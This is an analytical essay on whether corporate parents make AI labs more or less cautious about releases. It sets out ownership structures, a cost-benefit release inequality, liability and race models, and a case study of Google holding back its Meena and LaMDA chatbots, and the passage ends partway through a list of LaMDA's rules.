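# Whether Corporate Parents Make AI Labs More Cautious or Less

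## Which AI labs have a corporate parent, and what counts as caution

Some of the labs that build the most capable AI models, including Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belong to a larger company with other businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no parent company. One view is that a rich, famous parent has more to lose from a bad release and so holds its lab back, as Google did with its chatbot LaMDA before 2022. The opposing view is that a parent rushes its lab as soon as a rival threatens its main source of income, as Google did after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Since both examples involve Google, a parent's effect may depend on the timing as much as on who the parent is.

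A corporate parent is a company that controls an AI lab and also runs other substantial businesses. A parent-owned lab is a subsidiary or division of such a company. No other operating company controls an independent lab, though the lab may have large investors and buy its computing power from them. The parent's core business is the one that earns most of its profit, such as search advertising at Google.

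### Owning shares and having control

Control is the power to choose the people who run a lab and to overrule them. A very large shareholder usually has this power, but in AI it often does not. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public* reports that after the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26%. But the Foundation controls the business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft's share had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

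Infobae, citing TechCrunch, also reports that Microsoft gave up its control of OpenAI in October 2025, whereas OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit had controlled the for-profit arm all along. The disagreement is presumably about contractual rights, such as Microsoft's position as exclusive cloud supplier, which can bind a lab tightly without letting anyone else run it. Either way, the commercial tie remains strong. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than Xbox brought in.

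Anthropic's share classes separate its corporate investors from control of the company. According to its public offering prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of a class of non-voting stock. A company set up by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects the majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Amazon and Google cannot overrule it, although the filing projected that they would own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

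Investors without votes can still influence a lab. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A revenue target gives a lab a reason to release sooner, even if the investor has no board seat. So "independent" describes who makes the decisions, and an independent lab may face much of the commercial pressure that people associate with a parent.

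### The main developers and their owners in late 2026

| Developer | Who controls it | Stock listing | Kind of lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through Google | Alphabet: Nasdaq | Parent-owned |
| Meta's AI division | Meta Platforms | Meta: Nasdaq | Parent-owned |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Microsoft: Nasdaq | Parent-owned |
| Amazon's AI division | Amazon | Amazon: Nasdaq | Parent-owned |
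| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Group | Alibaba: New York and Hong Kong | Parent-owned |
| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX: Nasdaq, since June 2026 | Parent-owned, with doubts |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | None | Independent |
| Anthropic | Its founders, and a trust that elects most of the board | Nasdaq, since November 2026 | Independent |
| Mistral | Founders and outside investors | None as of 2025 | Independent |
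| DeepSeek | Its founder, who also controls a hedge fund | None as of 2025 | Doubtful |
| Z.ai | Founders and outside investors | Hong Kong, since January 2026 | Independent |

Recent stock market listings blur the contrast between parent-owned and independent labs. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion in June 2026, after merging with xAI (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic broke that record in November by raising $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), and its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading (Khaleej Times, 2026, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that the company expects to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). In 2022 it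 was roughly true that only parent-owned labs had great wealth and a share price to protect, but it no longer is.

xAI fits the definition of a parent-owned lab and is still a poor specimen of one. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, folded it in as SpaceXAI and later renamed the unit SpaceXSI, as Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Bundles Grok, X, And Cursor Into New Subscription Tiers* recounts. Elon Musk led both companies before the deal, and he holds 82% of SpaceX's votes after its listing, according to Mint's *SpaceX Q3 2026 results* (2026). If SpaceX restrains xAI, then, Musk is restraining himself. Nor is AI a sideline there: it brought in $7.56 billion of SpaceX's $14.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from renting data centres to other developers, Anthropic and Google among them. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype* cautions that the revenue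 ranking leaves open which unit is the most profitable, so it is hard to say what SpaceX's core business now is.

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's backing. High-Flyer is a substantial business, but it sells nothing to the general public that a chatbot scandal could hurt sales of, and no rival's chatbot threatens its trading profits. Neither of the two views about parents therefore applies well to DeepSeek, and it is best left out of both groups.

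Microsoft and Amazon complicate matters in a different way, because each runs its own lab and also holds a large stake in another company's. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and holds stakes in two other companies: Anthropic and, according to Mint, about 6% of SpaceX.

Most parent-owned AI labs are legally divisions, though people often call them all "subsidiaries". A division is part of the parent company, so the parent signs its contracts and pays any damages a court orders for its products. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own directors, assets and debts, and the parent is not normally liable for those debts. Microsoft AI and the AI groups at Meta and Amazon are divisions. Google DeepMind is a mixture of the two. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group inside Google.

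### Five forms of caution

A lab's intentions are hard to observe, so it is better to define caution by conduct. Five forms leave some trace:

- withholding or delaying a model that the lab could release;
- restricting it, for example to selected customers or with some abilities switched off;
- testing it for dangerous abilities before release;
- disclosing its risks, and disclosing incidents when they happen;
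- accepting binding limits in advance, before anyone knows what they will cost.

The first two are release decisions, choices to make a model available now, later, in restricted form or not at all. The five don't move together. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine developers. Anthropic got the best grade for sharing information, but the index's first recommendation to the company was to reverse the weakening of its pause commitments. The same report calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

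Some of the divergence arises because outsiders see only part of what labs do. A model that a lab quietly shelves may leave no record. A lab that tests thoroughly finds more problems and has more to disclose, so the more careful developer may report more incidents. The forms of caution can also conflict, because a company worried about its reputation has reason both to withhold a troubling model and to keep quiet about why.

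A lab can be cautious about embarrassing output, catastrophic harm, or both. Embarrassing output includes insulting a user, inventing a scandal about a politician, or drawing something offensive, and it damages the company's brand quickly and publicly. Catastrophic harm includes help with a biological weapon, an automated attack on infrastructure, or an AI system that its developer can no longer control. Such events are rare or have not yet happened, most of the victims would have no connection to the company, and investigators might never trace the harm to one model. A firm can therefore be very strict about embarrassing output while being careless about catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute grades current harms and existential safety separately, and it gave both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a C- for current harms and an F for existential safety.

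The line between embarrassing and dangerous failures is not always clear. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they say a chatbot encouraged. Still, a parent's decision to block a rude or unreliable chatbot is evidence of how it protects its brand, and only weak evidence of how it would treat a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Safety frameworks, pause commitments and model cards

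A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with one, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most frameworks are built from if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as enabling a novice to make a known biological weapon, tests whether a model has it, and promises particular safeguards if it does. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" level, and during development as well for a model at the "Critical" level. The frameworks deal almost entirely with catastrophic harm. They also now have some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European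 Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories for a framework, and that a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small fine for Microsoft, which receives about $1 million from OpenAI every thirteen minutes.

A pause commitment is a promise, inside a framework, to stop developing or deploying a model if the safeguards are inadequate. It is the closest thing the field has to a binding limit. METR counted nine of twelve developers that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that set them for halting development; Amazon and xAI set them only for deployment. The wording is often soft, and Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached even to decisions as large as a pause. They also found that the frameworks often did not state who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute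 reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Two of these four developers have a corporate parent.

A model card, or system card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Readers can use it to check whether the developer ran the tests on that model that its framework promises for models in general. The card's date also matters, because publishing it with the model lets users and critics judge the release as it happens, while publishing it weeks later only lets the developer explain a decision already made. However, the developer writes the card and chooses much of what goes in it.

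### Four comparisons and what confounds them

One approach is to follow a single parent over time. Google before and after ChatGPT is the natural case, because the owner, the brand and the core business stayed the same while the competition changed. But the technology also changed, and a chatbot that was too unreliable to release in 2021 may have been good enough in 2023. Over a longer period, regulation can change too, so a company that publishes more about its risks in 2026 than it did in 2022 may only be obeying new law.

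One way to study a parent's effect is to compare a lab before and after it gains one. DeepMind joined Google in 2014, long before it had a chatbot to release, so xAI is the only useful case. The Future of Life Institute ranked xAI fourth in its winter 2025 index and seventh in its summer 2026 index, and SpaceX bought the lab in between. This drop is very weak evidence that the parent made xAI less cautious. It is a single case, Musk was in charge throughout, and the later index used evidence only up to 3 June, four months after the deal. The institute had also added two new measures of current harm between the two rankings.

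A large company and an independent lab sometimes release products built on much the same technology, as Microsoft and OpenAI do with OpenAI's models. Comparing how they release these products does the most to rule out the excuse that a model was not ready. But the two firms are seldom in the same position. The second to release has seen what went wrong for the first, and a newcomer with no established product has less to lose than the market leader.

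Finally, comparing all the parent-owned labs with all the independent ones gives the most cases, but still only a handful. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, four have a parent, four are independent and one is DeepSeek. Independent labs took first, second and last place. Founders' beliefs are an obvious explanation for this spread. Anthropic's charter commits it to responsible development and OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whereas the leaders of Mistral, which is also independent, play down the risks of advanced AI. The capability of a lab's models also matters, because a developer whose models trail the leaders' has fewer dangerous abilities to test for and less reason to hold anything back.

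Governments also make some of the decisions that look like a lab's own. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, so the suspension is not evidence of Anthropic's caution. In China, the government's influence may outweigh any effect of ownership. Alibaba Cloud has a parent and Z.ai does not, but their overall scores were nearly identical, at 0.87 and 0.88 out of 4.3, and the index attributes both scores largely to Chinese regulation.

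## How a parent changes the costs and benefits of a release

Once a lab has an AI model ready, its owner can release it now or wait. Waiting means giving up sales and perhaps letting a rival get ahead. Releasing means accepting some chance of a harm that the owner has to pay for. A corporate parent changes both sides of this choice, and a simple inequality shows how. A firm releases now if

G + qB > p(min(H, A) + R)

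The left side is what the firm gains by not waiting, and the right side is what it expects to lose:

- G is the net gain from the release, after subtracting any sales that the new product takes from the firm's old ones;
- B is the value of the core business, and q is the added chance of losing it by waiting;
- p is the chance that the release causes a harm, and H is the size of that harm;
- A is the value of the assets a court can reach, and min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A, because a firm can't pay out more than it has;
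- R is the damage that the same event does to the firm's other businesses.

The numbers in this illustration are not estimates for any real company, but the parent's assets are a realistic size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each.

### A worked example

All amounts are in billions of dollars. Let p be 1%, H be 50 and G be 0.1.

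A start-up has assets of 2 and no other business, so R and B are both zero. It expects to lose 1% of 2, or 0.02, which is less than 0.1, so it releases. The expected harm to everyone else is 1% of 50, or 0.5, which is 25 times the start-up's own expected loss.

A parent has assets of 500 and would lose another 100 in its other businesses. It expects to lose 1% of 150, or 1.5, so it waits.

Much of this difference comes from wealth alone. If R were zero, the parent would still expect to lose 0.5 and would still wait, and so would an independent lab with assets of 500. This matters because some independent labs are now wealthy too. They don't have a parent's other businesses, however, so R and B don't apply to them.

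Suppose a rival threatens the parent's core business, worth 1,000. The parent releases once 0.1 + 1,000q exceeds 1.5, or when q passes 0.14%, about one chance in 700. If each month of delay added 0.1 percentage points to q, the parent would wait about six weeks. It would therefore release even if it thought the rival was unlikely to win. Google's change of course after ChatGPT is the obvious real case for comparison.

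The inequality also gives the highest p at which each firm will release. That limit is 5% for the start-up and 0.07% for the parent without a rival. If q is 1%, the same parent's limit rises to 6.7%, so it accepts more risk than the start-up does.

| Case | Gain from releasing now | Firm's expected loss | Expected harm to others | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, H = 50 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | Releases |
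| Parent, H = 50, no rival | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Waits |
| Parent, H = 50, q = 1% | 10.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Releases |
| Start-up, H = 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 | Releases |
| Parent, H = 5,000, no rival | 0.1 | 6 | 50 | Waits |
| Parent, H = 5,000, q = 1% | 10.1 | 6 | 50 | Releases |

### Too much caution and too little

A parent can be more cautious than the harm warrants because R is a private loss. If a scandal drives customers to another search engine, a competitor gains the sales the parent loses, so society loses much less than the parent does. In the example, the parent acts as if the expected harm were 1.5, when it is 0.5. If G were 1, the release would earn twice its expected harm, but the parent would still hold it back. Users would also miss out on the product's benefits, which G leaves out because it counts only the firm's profit.

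When the harm is very large, the parent is instead not careful enough. If H is 5,000, the parent can pay at most 500, a tenth of the harm. Its expected loss rises from 1.5 to 6, while the expected harm to others rises from 0.5 to 50, so its incentive to be careful is much weaker relative to the danger. It still has 300 times as much at stake as the start-up, whose expected loss is unchanged. The parent is too careful until H reaches A + R, here 600, and not careful enough beyond that. Even 6 overstates the parent's expected loss, since a parent that has paid out all its assets has no other businesses left for R to damage.

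It then takes less pressure from a rival than it should to make the parent release. With H at 5,000, the parent releases once q passes 0.59%. If it had to bear the whole harm, it would wait until q reached about 5%.

Some harms would be too large for any court to collect on. As a possible remedy, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, discusses punitive damages for smaller "near miss" accidents that reveal the same danger, but a catastrophe may come without any near misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms also have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. In the example with H at 50, if investigators traced the harm to the parent only one time in twenty, the parent's expected loss would fall from 1.5 to 0.075, and it would release even without a rival.

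### The judgment-proof problem

The term min(H, A) comes from the economics of accidents. A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. A $100,000 judgment is no worse for that person than a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

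Shavell separates the decision whether to do something risky from the decision how much care to take while doing it. Care costs x and lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). In the notation above, a firm should go ahead only if its benefit exceeds x + p(x)H. A judgment-proof firm goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)A, which is a lower threshold. It also takes less care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none. The release inequality is Shavell's condition for going ahead, with the cost of care included in G and the terms for other businesses added.

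This result depends on strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. Shavell finds the problem milder under negligence because a firm that takes due care pays nothing, which can make care worthwhile even for a firm that couldn't cover the full damage. But for the same reason, negligence doesn't discourage a firm that has taken due care from releasing a dangerous model. In the example, the start-up's expected loss would fall to zero and the parent's to 1, all of it from R, because customers can leave whether or not a court finds fault.

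The parent's legal structure also affects A. Suppose the parent keeps the lab in a subsidiary with assets of 2, and courts limit liability to those assets. The parent then expects to lose 1% of 102, or 1.02. It still waits, but only to protect its other businesses. Shavell suggests extending liability to a parent company, which would help as long as the parent has assets at stake and can control the subsidiary.

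Shavell also assumes that a firm can lose only its current assets. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, points to later research by Evans and Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt firm also lose its future profits. This can make a small firm with good prospects very careful if lawsuits are what is most likely to bankrupt it. If the firm is more likely to fail from lack of revenue, it takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts. Trout thinks this is true of many AI start-ups. B = 0 is therefore too simple for the start-up in the example, which may lose all its future profits by waiting.

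Evidence from environmental liability supports the basic effect. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem in young companies selling AI legal advice, whose possible liabilities far exceed their limited funds.

### The replacement effect

G is a net gain, which matters a lot for an established company because a release can replace profit it already earns. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would, a result now known as the replacement effect. Arrow considered an invention that lowers the cost of making a product. An outside inventor earns nothing from the old method and so gains the whole profit from the new one, while the monopolist gains only the increase over its existing profit. Suppose search advertising earns 100 a year and a chatbot that replaced it would earn 110. A newcomer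 would gain 110 from launching the chatbot, and the search company would gain 10.

The example therefore understates the parent's reluctance by giving both firms the same G. This reluctance has nothing to do with safety, but an outsider who sees only the delay can't tell whether a company is protecting its advertising or worried about harm.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent and that barriers kept everyone else out of its market. Without those barriers, the conclusion can reverse. If another firm is going to launch the chatbot anyway, the search company can no longer count on keeping its 100 by doing nothing. It must either compete for the new profits or lose the old ones with nothing to replace them. In the inequality, this is the change from a small G to a large qB. The same core business that slowed a parent's release can therefore speed it up once a rival is going to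 launch.

### The race model

The example treats q as fixed, but q depends on what rivals do, and they are making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

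A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e is halved in the two-team race, both teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

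When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if e is 0.5, but only 0.3 if e is 1. More information can raise the chance of disaster, from 50% to 67% in the two-team race with μ and e at 1.

Ownership fits naturally into e, though the paper doesn't discuss it. A parent whose core business would not survive a rival's success has a high e. A stake in the rival should lower e, as Alphabet's holding in Anthropic may do. The parent's money might also buy a longer lead, which would allow more safety, so the effect of ownership could go either way.

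The model makes strong assumptions: the first team to finish takes everything, cutting safety always speeds a team up, and a disaster is equally bad for every team. The last assumption rules out the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm escapes much of the loss. Shavell's model has the opposite limitation, because its firm can avoid paying for damage it causes but has no competitors. The release inequality combines the two ideas but leaves out the feedback between firms, in which one early release raises q for everyone else and prompts another early release.

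Competition can also make products safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies small, frequent errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms using an AI model to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The company supplying the model may invest too little, because it doesn't capture all the value of a safer one. A parent that puts its lab's model into its own products both supplies and uses the model, so it may have more reason to fix such errors than a lab that only supplies others. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. Trout is pessimistic that competition will reduce those, because preventing a rare disaster wins few customers.

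### What the inequality leaves out

A lab can give some users access to a model before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) considers AI models that help both the people who fix software flaws and the people who exploit them. Releasing to the defenders first gives them a head start, but the lab has to weigh this against the drawbacks of delaying the wider release. A parent under threat might prefer a staggered release to releasing to everyone at once or not at all.

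It also treats the firm as one person who maximises its value, but real managers have their own bonuses and careers to think about. An executive may be blamed for losing a market but have left the company by the time a slow-moving harm appears. Another may fear a scandal much more than shareholders do. Founders may care about something other than money. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents.

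Regulation can add a fine to the right side or take the decision away from the firm. California's maximum fine is 0.001 in the units used here, which is too small to change any decision in the table.

Finally, the inequality assumes that everyone in the firm agrees on p. The parent without a rival releases if p is 0.05% and waits if p is 1%, but no test can reliably distinguish those two probabilities for a kind of harm that has never happened. A safety team and a product team could agree on every other figure and still reach opposite conclusions, in which case the decision depends on whose estimate the firm uses.

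## Reputation: why Google did not release LaMDA

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not let the public talk to it freely during that time. In the release inequality, qB was close to zero because no rival yet threatened Google's core business, while R, the damage a bad release could do to the rest of the company, was potentially enormous. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business, gives the fullest account of the chatbot's history. It reports that Alphabet took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. A scandal that drove away 1% of Alphabet's revenue would have cost $2.8 billion a year.

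### From Meena to LaMDA

The chatbot began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, and was first called Meena. Google described it publicly in January 2020. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reported how often people judged its replies to be sensible and specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, compared with 86% for humans. MIT Technology Review noted that Mitsuku, an older prize-winning chatbot, scored 56%. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was withholding even a research demo from outsiders because of the challenges of safety and bias, but they left open the possibility of sharing the model itself some months later.

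Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, later said that the team had wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with its text generator GPT-2. He said Google's leaders refused because, in their view, Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted its seven AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. A Google spokesman told the Journal only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons. Google's public statement and Nemade's account therefore agree about 2020.

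Noam Shazeer joined the project next. He had helped invent the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all modern chatbots. The team renamed its program LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The largest version had 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about 50 times as many as Meena (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022).

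Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, showed LaMDA at Google's annual conference in May 2021. He played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. People briefed on the matter told the Journal that researchers had prepared the examples only days before. Two Google vice presidents listed bias, hateful speech and misleading information among the risks in a blog post that month, *LaMDA*, and called minimising such risks their "highest priority".

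De Freitas and Shazeer had also been looking since 2020 for ways to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, a voice assistant with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives did not offer a public demo. When the two researchers prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay, without promising a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot start-up that families later sued. Most of this account comes from unnamed people, and both men declined to speak to the Journal, but Shazeer said in a video interview that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

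The evidence for the next attempt is weaker. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, told the Journal that Google considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference. He said the company dropped the idea after his conclusions caused controversy internally. He gave Futurism a different date, saying that Google was about to release something in autumn 2022 but abandoned it partly because of safety concerns he had raised. Both accounts give Lemoine himself an important role in the decision. Google fired him in July 2022 and says his concerns had no merit.

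In August of that year, Google did begin giving people limited access to LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google (2022) described the app's three demos when it reached New Zealand. One let users name a place and explore it in imagination, one broke a goal into a list of smaller tasks, and one let users have an open-ended conversation about dogs.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days later, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was still stressing the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" of AI (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing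 its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports their argument that a chatbot's mistakes could damage users' trust in Google's existing products. Both articles rely on CNBC's report of the meeting.

### Testing the explanations

Reputation is one of at least five possible reasons for the delay. Google may also have cared about harm to users for its own sake, thought the product was not good enough, balked at the cost of answering each query, or wanted to protect its search advertising from a product that could replace it. Google's decision to keep chatbots out of its search engine is consistent with all five. Two narrower decisions are more useful for telling them apart. Google refused even a limited release of Meena, and it restricted the 2022 demos by topic.

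| Possible reason | Would it explain refusing a limited release of Meena? | Would it explain restricting the 2022 demos by topic? |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Yes, since one offensive screenshot can cause a scandal | Yes |
| Harm to users | Weakly, since there would be few testers, who would expect faults | Yes |
| Poor quality | Weakly, for the same reason | Yes |
| Cost per query | No, since few users cost little | No, since a chat about dogs costs as much as any other |
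| Search advertising | No, since so few users would not affect it | Partly, since a bot limited to dogs can't replace search |

Cost is the weakest explanation. LaMDA was expensive to run by the standards of a search engine. It drafted several replies to each message, discarded those it rated unsafe and ranked the rest, and it could consult a search tool several times before answering. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. That is a reason to hesitate before offering one to billions of people, but hardly a reason to turn down a small demo. Neither Nemade nor Pichai gave cost as the explanation.

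The advertising explanation has better support, though mostly for the decision about search. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post report from January 2023, draws on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. Google employees had sent memos for years proposing chat in search. They also understood that the company hesitated because a single answer leaves less room for advertisements, and because Google might be liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarised. The loss of advertising space is the replacement effect, and it would have given Google a reason to wait even if LaMDA had never made a mistake.

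The Journal's sources said that years of controversy had left executives wary of what a public demo could do to both Google's reputation and its search business. A chatbot could reduce Google's advertising revenue by answering users' questions itself, or by making errors that lead people to distrust Google. Only the loss from distrust is part of R, and only that loss could result from a small demo.

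There is good evidence that LaMDA was unreliable. Thoppilan and colleagues had people check its statements about the world, and outside sources supported 73.2% of the responses that contained such statements. When LaMDA played Mount Everest, about 30% of its responses contained facts that the checkers couldn't trace to a known source. When it recommended music, about 7% of its responses had a broken link. Its responses were also less safe than people's, although the researchers had designed the test questions to be especially hard.

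But ChatGPT also gave confident wrong answers, and more than a million people used it in its first five days. A Google employee told the Post that OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for" than the established companies and could get away with more. If so, how good a chatbot needed to be depended on which company released it, and concerns about quality were partly concerns about reputation. Google also quickly lowered its own standard. When it announced Bard in February 2023, it said it wanted testers to have the chatbot even if it wasn't perfect.

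LaMDA probably also wasn't ready partly because Google's earlier refusals to release it had prevented the company from improving it with public feedback. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the Post that OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that OpenAI had gained a real advantage by releasing its models and collecting people's ratings of the answers. Shazeer said that engagement at Character.AI rose by more than 30% the first time he applied users' feedback.

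Concern about harm is the hardest motive to separate from concern about reputation, because the same racist remark hurts the user and embarrasses the company. Google's treatment of its own critics is some evidence of which mattered more. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its Ethical AI team, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA and complained about it. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. She told the Post that the people warning of harm never had any power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." A company that fears harm most has a reason to keep such critics involved, while one that fears bad publicity has a reason to hold the chatbot back and discourage the paper. Gebru is not a neutral witness, and Google promised in May 2021 to double the size of its AI ethics group.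 But other employees told the Post that the company had kept new technology out of its products for fear of bad publicity.

The staff meeting is some further evidence that concern for its reputation kept Google from releasing LaMDA. Executives tend to give their noblest reasons in public, but Pichai and Dean talked about reputation to their own employees. Their answer was still convenient, since it implied that Google could have matched ChatGPT if it had wanted to.

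I think reputation best explains the refused demos, with quality close behind, while advertising helps explain the slow pace in search. Google's fear for its reputation need not have been very strong, though. Gebru thinks Google lacked a business incentive strong enough to risk its reputation. In the inequality, that is a small G, and if G is close to zero, even a modest R is enough to stop a release.

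### What Pichai and Brin said later

Pichai has since put more weight on quality. At a conference in 2025, he said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that it had not yet reached a level at which people would have been okay with Google releasing it (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, he said that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had no complete version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. He added that Google, with its background in search, may have had a higher bar for quality.

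These accounts come from the person who made the decisions, three or more years later, and present a missed opportunity as evidence of high standards. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) largely repeats that claim. The accounts are also hard to reconcile with the team's experience, since De Freitas and Shazeer left after more than a year of refusals and Pichai would not promise them a release.

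Still, some evidence from the time supports Pichai. In January 2022 Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, called the work on a safety measure "very early", and Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that their model was not the final version. In September 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced his answer, Pichai said there was "a long way to go" (Fortune, 2022), though he had been asked whether AI was sentient. But Thoppilan and colleagues had already used people's ratings to train LaMDA to filter out unsafe replies, which made it significantly safer. It isn't clear whether the toxic version Pichai remembers included this filter.

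Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, gave a less flattering account in December 2025. He said that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting in the technology, and that it was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. His account is more believable than a boast because it admits a mistake, although he had given up day-to-day management in 2019. His remarks also suggest a sixth explanation, that Google's leaders didn't think chatbots were important, in which case some of the company's apparent caution was neglect.

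### What kind of harm Google feared

The LaMDA team wrote down what the chatbot should never say. Thoppilan and colleagues list the rules in three groups:

- avoiding harm, which covers self-harm, violence, explicit sexual descriptions, shocking profanity, and medical or financial advice;
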